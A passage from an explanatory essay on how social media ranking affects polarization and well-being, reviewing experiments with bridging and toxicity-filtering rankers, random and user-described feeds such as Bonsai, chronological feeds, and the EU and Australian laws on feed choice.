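The evidence that bridging itself helps is weaker than the combined result suggests. Diverse Approval is the closest to the definition of bridging, but it had no significant effect on polarization. Promoting constructive wording had a significant effect only when the ranker also moved insults and outrage down. The experiment was too small to show that any ranker was better than another. Still, the pattern fits the earlier finding that the amount of hostility in a feed matters more than which side its posts come from.

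People spent about 19 seconds a day longer on X on average with the new rankers, which suggests that X's own ranker was not already keeping them there as long as possible. Of the five rankers, only Diverse Approval reduced time on X. At least on X, then, a less hostile feed need not reduce engagement, which matters to companies. The researchers do not know why people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit.

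Users liked the new feeds slightly less. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline, which would be expected from selective exposure, since Add News brought in news from varied outlets and Challenging Stereotypes brought in posts that contradict what people expect of each party. Both also showed posts by strangers in slots that might have gone to accounts the user followed. The ranker that moved toxic posts down did not significantly worsen people's experience, so it has the best overall record of the five.

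Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker, partly because their extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Users who become less polarized may also share fewer polarizing posts, and people would have less to gain from writing them. Other interventions, such as a single conversation or video, lower partisan hostility by 5.4 degrees on average, but a platform can run a ranker continuously, while it can't hold a conversation with every user each week.

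Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky, according to the team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Users there could choose these feeds, which would test whether anyone wants them.

### Hiding toxic posts

Moving a toxic post down the feed still lets people see it if they keep scrolling. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that hid such posts completely. For six weeks, a browser extension removed posts and comments from Facebook, X and Reddit if Perspective estimated that more than a third of people would call them toxic. Of the 664 participants, some took part during the 2024 election campaign and others outside it.

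The researchers measured symptoms of anxiety and depression with two standard questionnaires. Without the abuse, people's symptoms increased by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still higher than expected twelve weeks after the start.

For part of the control group, the extension hid a similar number of harmless posts at random, in case losing posts of any kind bothered people. This had no effect on symptoms.

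Loneliness is the most likely explanation, since it rose by 0.34 standard deviations. When Dana's classmate rants about a new law, she learns from the post what he is worried about and what their friends are arguing over. The filter removes that information along with the rudeness. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from ordinary users and fewer from celebrities and organisations. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where people connect through shared subjects more than through friendships.

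Most of the toxic political posts the filter removed, among those whose side was clear, came from the user's own side. Homophily makes this likely, because people mostly follow others who share their politics. A filter meant to protect Dana from strangers' mockery would therefore also hide a good deal of her own side's anger.

These results need repeating in a larger group. The challenge involved many more people and found no effect on well-being, but it measured good moods instead of symptoms, and none of its rankers hid every toxic post. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but people could still feel lonelier over the following weeks.

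Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still see a reason for platforms to moderate, because hateful posts can lead to violence against people who never see them. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or filtering posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers. Lighter filtering would keep friends in touch, but it would also leave in the feed any hostility that spreads through friendships.

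### Random posts and posts from the other side

A platform could instead keep its score and reserve some places in the feed for posts that would otherwise score too low to appear. In the toy model of friendship, a few chance meetings kept two groups from separating. Random posts in a feed might do the same.

ROC HCI, a research group at the University of Rochester, has tested this idea. The group's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* reports that people's beliefs tended to move towards the views they saw repeatedly, and that people became more open to other views when the recommendations included more randomness. Its paper *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (2024) measured private beliefs, which can differ from what people post. The experiments randomised people's connections as well as the recommendations, so changing only a platform's ranker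 might have a smaller effect.

Adding a few random posts to a feed would add little politics. Suppose X gave seven of the 35 places in Dana's feed to random posts. If one post in ten on the platform were political, and half of those leaned right, she would see about one extra conservative post every three visits. The other random posts, on cooking, football and everything else, would help stop her feed from filling up with one subject, such as comedy, but would hardly change which political arguments she hears.

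Large amounts of random content drive people away, as they did in Kalra's trial of random delivery. Filling a few places in the feed at random may still be worthwhile as exploration.

A platform that wants Dana to hear from conservatives could add conservative posts to her feed, but this approach has a poor record. Nyhan and colleagues increased how much people saw from the other side, but this didn't change their attitudes. In Bail's study, Republicans moved further right after seeing liberal messages for a month. The team behind the challenge thinks the Meta experiments failed to reduce polarization because they added posts from the other side in general rather than posts that bridge the divide.

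An example with invented numbers shows how different the two kinds of post can be.

| Post by a conservative | Republicans who would value it | Democrats who would value it |
|---|---|---|
| An activist mocks Democrats | 80% | 5% |
| A farmer explains what a flood did to his insurance | 55% | 45% |

A ranker that picks the conservative posts with the most support among conservatives would show Dana the activist's post. A ranker that scores each post by its support in the less favourable party would give the activist's post 5% and the farmer's 45%, so it would show her the farmer's. A measure of how much she sees from the other side would count both posts equally.

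Homophily makes posts like the activist's common. Most of his followers are Republicans, so he gains little from a Democrat's approval and loses nothing by insulting Democrats. If a ranker simply shows Dana his posts, she reads what he wrote for people who already agree with him.

Challenging Stereotypes tried to use homophily to reduce polarization. People tend to trust their own side, so Dana might consider a conservative idea more seriously if it came from a trade union. The idea is reasonable, but the ranker didn't significantly reduce polarization, and people enjoyed the feed less.

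A strict bridging ranker might show Dana almost nothing about abortion, one of the main issues in an election, because few posts about it would please both parties. It could also rank justified anger low, as the stricter score did with the appeal for flood victims. Stray and colleagues say they want conflict to become more constructive, not to disappear. It is not yet clear whether a ranker can distinguish constructive anger from unconstructive anger, and its mistakes would mostly harm people who have good reason to be angry.

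### Asking users what they want

Another approach is to ask users about posts rather than rely only on their clicks. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) report in *Bonsai* that platforms already ask some users whether a particular post was worth their time, train models to predict how everyone else would answer, and add these predictions to the engagement score.

Surveys that ask users which posts they want can correct for posts that people can't resist but don't want, but not for selective exposure, because people also say they want posts they agree with. When Milli and colleagues re-ordered tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less hostile mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side.

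Ranking by users' general values has the same weakness. The team that found a mismatch between X's feed and its users' values has built a browser extension that re-ranks posts by the values a user reports. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, warned in Stanford's summary that this is not a cure-all and could produce feeds that mostly echo personal tastes. The study found that people's values already matched those in posts from the accounts they followed, so a ranker that promotes matching values would add to the effect of homophily.

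Bonsai, which El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, lets users describe the feed they want in ordinary language. Dana might write that she wants baseball, local news and good jokes, with no arguments about national politics. A language model turns this into a list of possible sources and a set of rules about what to include and leave out. Bonsai then collects posts from those sources, uses a language model to score each one against the rules, and orders them by relevance, recency and popularity, in whatever proportions she chooses. She can read and edit every step.

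Fifteen Bluesky users tried the system over several weeks. Four worked hard on their feeds and thought the effort was worthwhile. Five were satisfied with the first version and changed little. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one. One participant, who had kept most politics out of a feed of science news, was very happy with the result but complained that it did not learn on its own. This person wanted more control over the feed without putting in more effort.

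Some participants were relieved that their likes no longer affected what they saw next. They could reply to a post without wondering how the reply would affect their feed. This would have kept Dana's problem from starting, because the feed would not have shown her more posts to argue with after she spent ten minutes arguing with a stranger.

The study was a first trial of a design, had no comparison group, and did not measure political opinions. Running a language model on every post would cost too much for a large platform. El Malki and colleagues suggest using a language model to set users' goals and cheaper models to do the daily ranking. They also worry that companies might offer such controls mainly for show, knowing that few people would use them. Instagram and Threads have announced controls over topics, and Elon Musk has promised that X users will be able to adjust their feeds by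 asking Grok.

All these designs return some control to users, whose choices still reflect homophily and selective exposure. A written instruction may even strengthen the effect. In Hart and colleagues' review, people choosing between two articles took the one that matched their views about 66% of the time, so someone who chooses each article separately still reads a fair amount from the other side. But if Dana writes a rule asking for posts by progressives, the feed applies it to every post, which makes a mild preference absolute.

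But her rule would stay the same until she edited it, whereas engagement ranking can strengthen a lean in her clicks. Her feed would be one-sided from the first day but would not drift. She would also know why it was one-sided, unlike with the feed she had in August. Someone who objects mainly to manipulation should prefer the written rule, but someone who mainly wants citizens to hear both sides may find it no better than the ranker.

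A platform could combine the two aims by letting users choose the subjects and tone of posts while keeping a minimum share for each viewpoint, like the rule De Pasquale and colleagues favour. Nobody has tested that combination on real users, and some would probably resent having part of their request ignored.

### Chronological order

The simplest way to stop engagement from affecting a feed is to go back to chronological order. What a user sees then depends mostly on homophily. Users also still follow accounts that the ranker led them to, which may be why switching people on X back to chronological feeds hardly changed their opinions.

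Companies dislike chronological feeds because people use them less. El Malki and colleagues cite figures from Twitter, where a group of users kept on a chronological feed for a long period saw about 38% fewer posts a day in November 2021. In Meta's 2020 experiments, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that platforms often cite such declines as evidence against what users say they prefer, and asks whether less scrolling would be bad for anyone but the companies.

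*Feed for good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024) compares the two kinds of feed in a mathematical model of people who learn from each other's posts. In the model, the ranking that maximises engagement relies too heavily on similarities between users and locks them in echo chambers. As the platform grows, users eventually learn nothing from each other.

A ranker that can search the whole platform for close matches does more harm on a large platform than on a small one, because a large platform has closer matches to find. Suppose users' opinions are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100. With 11 users, the person most like Dana is 10 points away and may know something she doesn't. With 1,001 users, that person is a tenth of a point away and will mostly repeat what she already thinks.

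Risco and Lleonart-Anguix found that chronological order was not enough to solve the problem, even though it does not select for close matches. This would make sense if most of the sorting happens when people choose whom to follow. However, their model is about learning and barely addresses hostility, which chronological feeds did reduce on Facebook and Twitter.

### A choice required by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Platforms responded by bringing back chronological feeds. The Act does not require them to make that version the default, so a user has to know about it and switch.

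Australia's government went somewhat further on 8 September 2026, when it announced a plan to make platforms notify new and existing users and ask which feed they want to see when they open the app (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). Users could choose personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media accounts.

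Parliament passed the plan on 25 November as part of the Digital Duty of Care Act, which also requires online services to prevent foreseeable harm. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports votes of 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate. To win the Greens' support, the government raised the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's global revenue. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law authoritarian and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador said the law would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

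The law has not yet changed anyone's feed. It should take effect at the end of 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Avustralya'da dijital güvenlik tedbirlerini içeren yasa tasarısı parlamentodan onay aldı* (2026). The government is consulting on rules that will specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work.

Hutchinson described the September plan as a switch to chronological defaults, but it is weaker than that because it gives users a choice instead of making the followed-accounts feed the default for everyone. Most experts would have preferred platforms to show recommendations only to people who ask for them, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). Many people ignore notifications and would presumably keep the ranked feed.

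The plan's second weakness is that it doesn't specify how platforms must order posts, as GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out. A platform might comply by showing only followed accounts but still ranking their posts by engagement. Dana would no longer see the stranger who mocked her party. She would see only posts from people she chose, most of whom vote as she does, with the most provocative posts at the top. That feed could be less politically varied than the ranked feed she has now.

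A platform can offer a good chronological tab but return users to the recommendations every time they open the app. The planned Australian law would address this by requiring platforms to remember the user's choice.

Polls suggest that many people would choose a feed of accounts they follow. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026), 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones.

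Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets these figures as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. A single poll can't show such a preference shift. People may use social media more because they enjoy ranked feeds, and age could explain both the enjoyment and the heavier use. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. In March 2023, only 38% of under-30s had preferred algorithmic feeds. That rise is a little more suggestive of changing tastes, but different people answered the two polls, and the feeds had changed in between.

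A law that lets users choose whether to keep a ranked feed will probably have the least effect on the people who scroll the most, because they are more likely than other users to keep it. These people also see the most ranked posts and reply to the most strangers.
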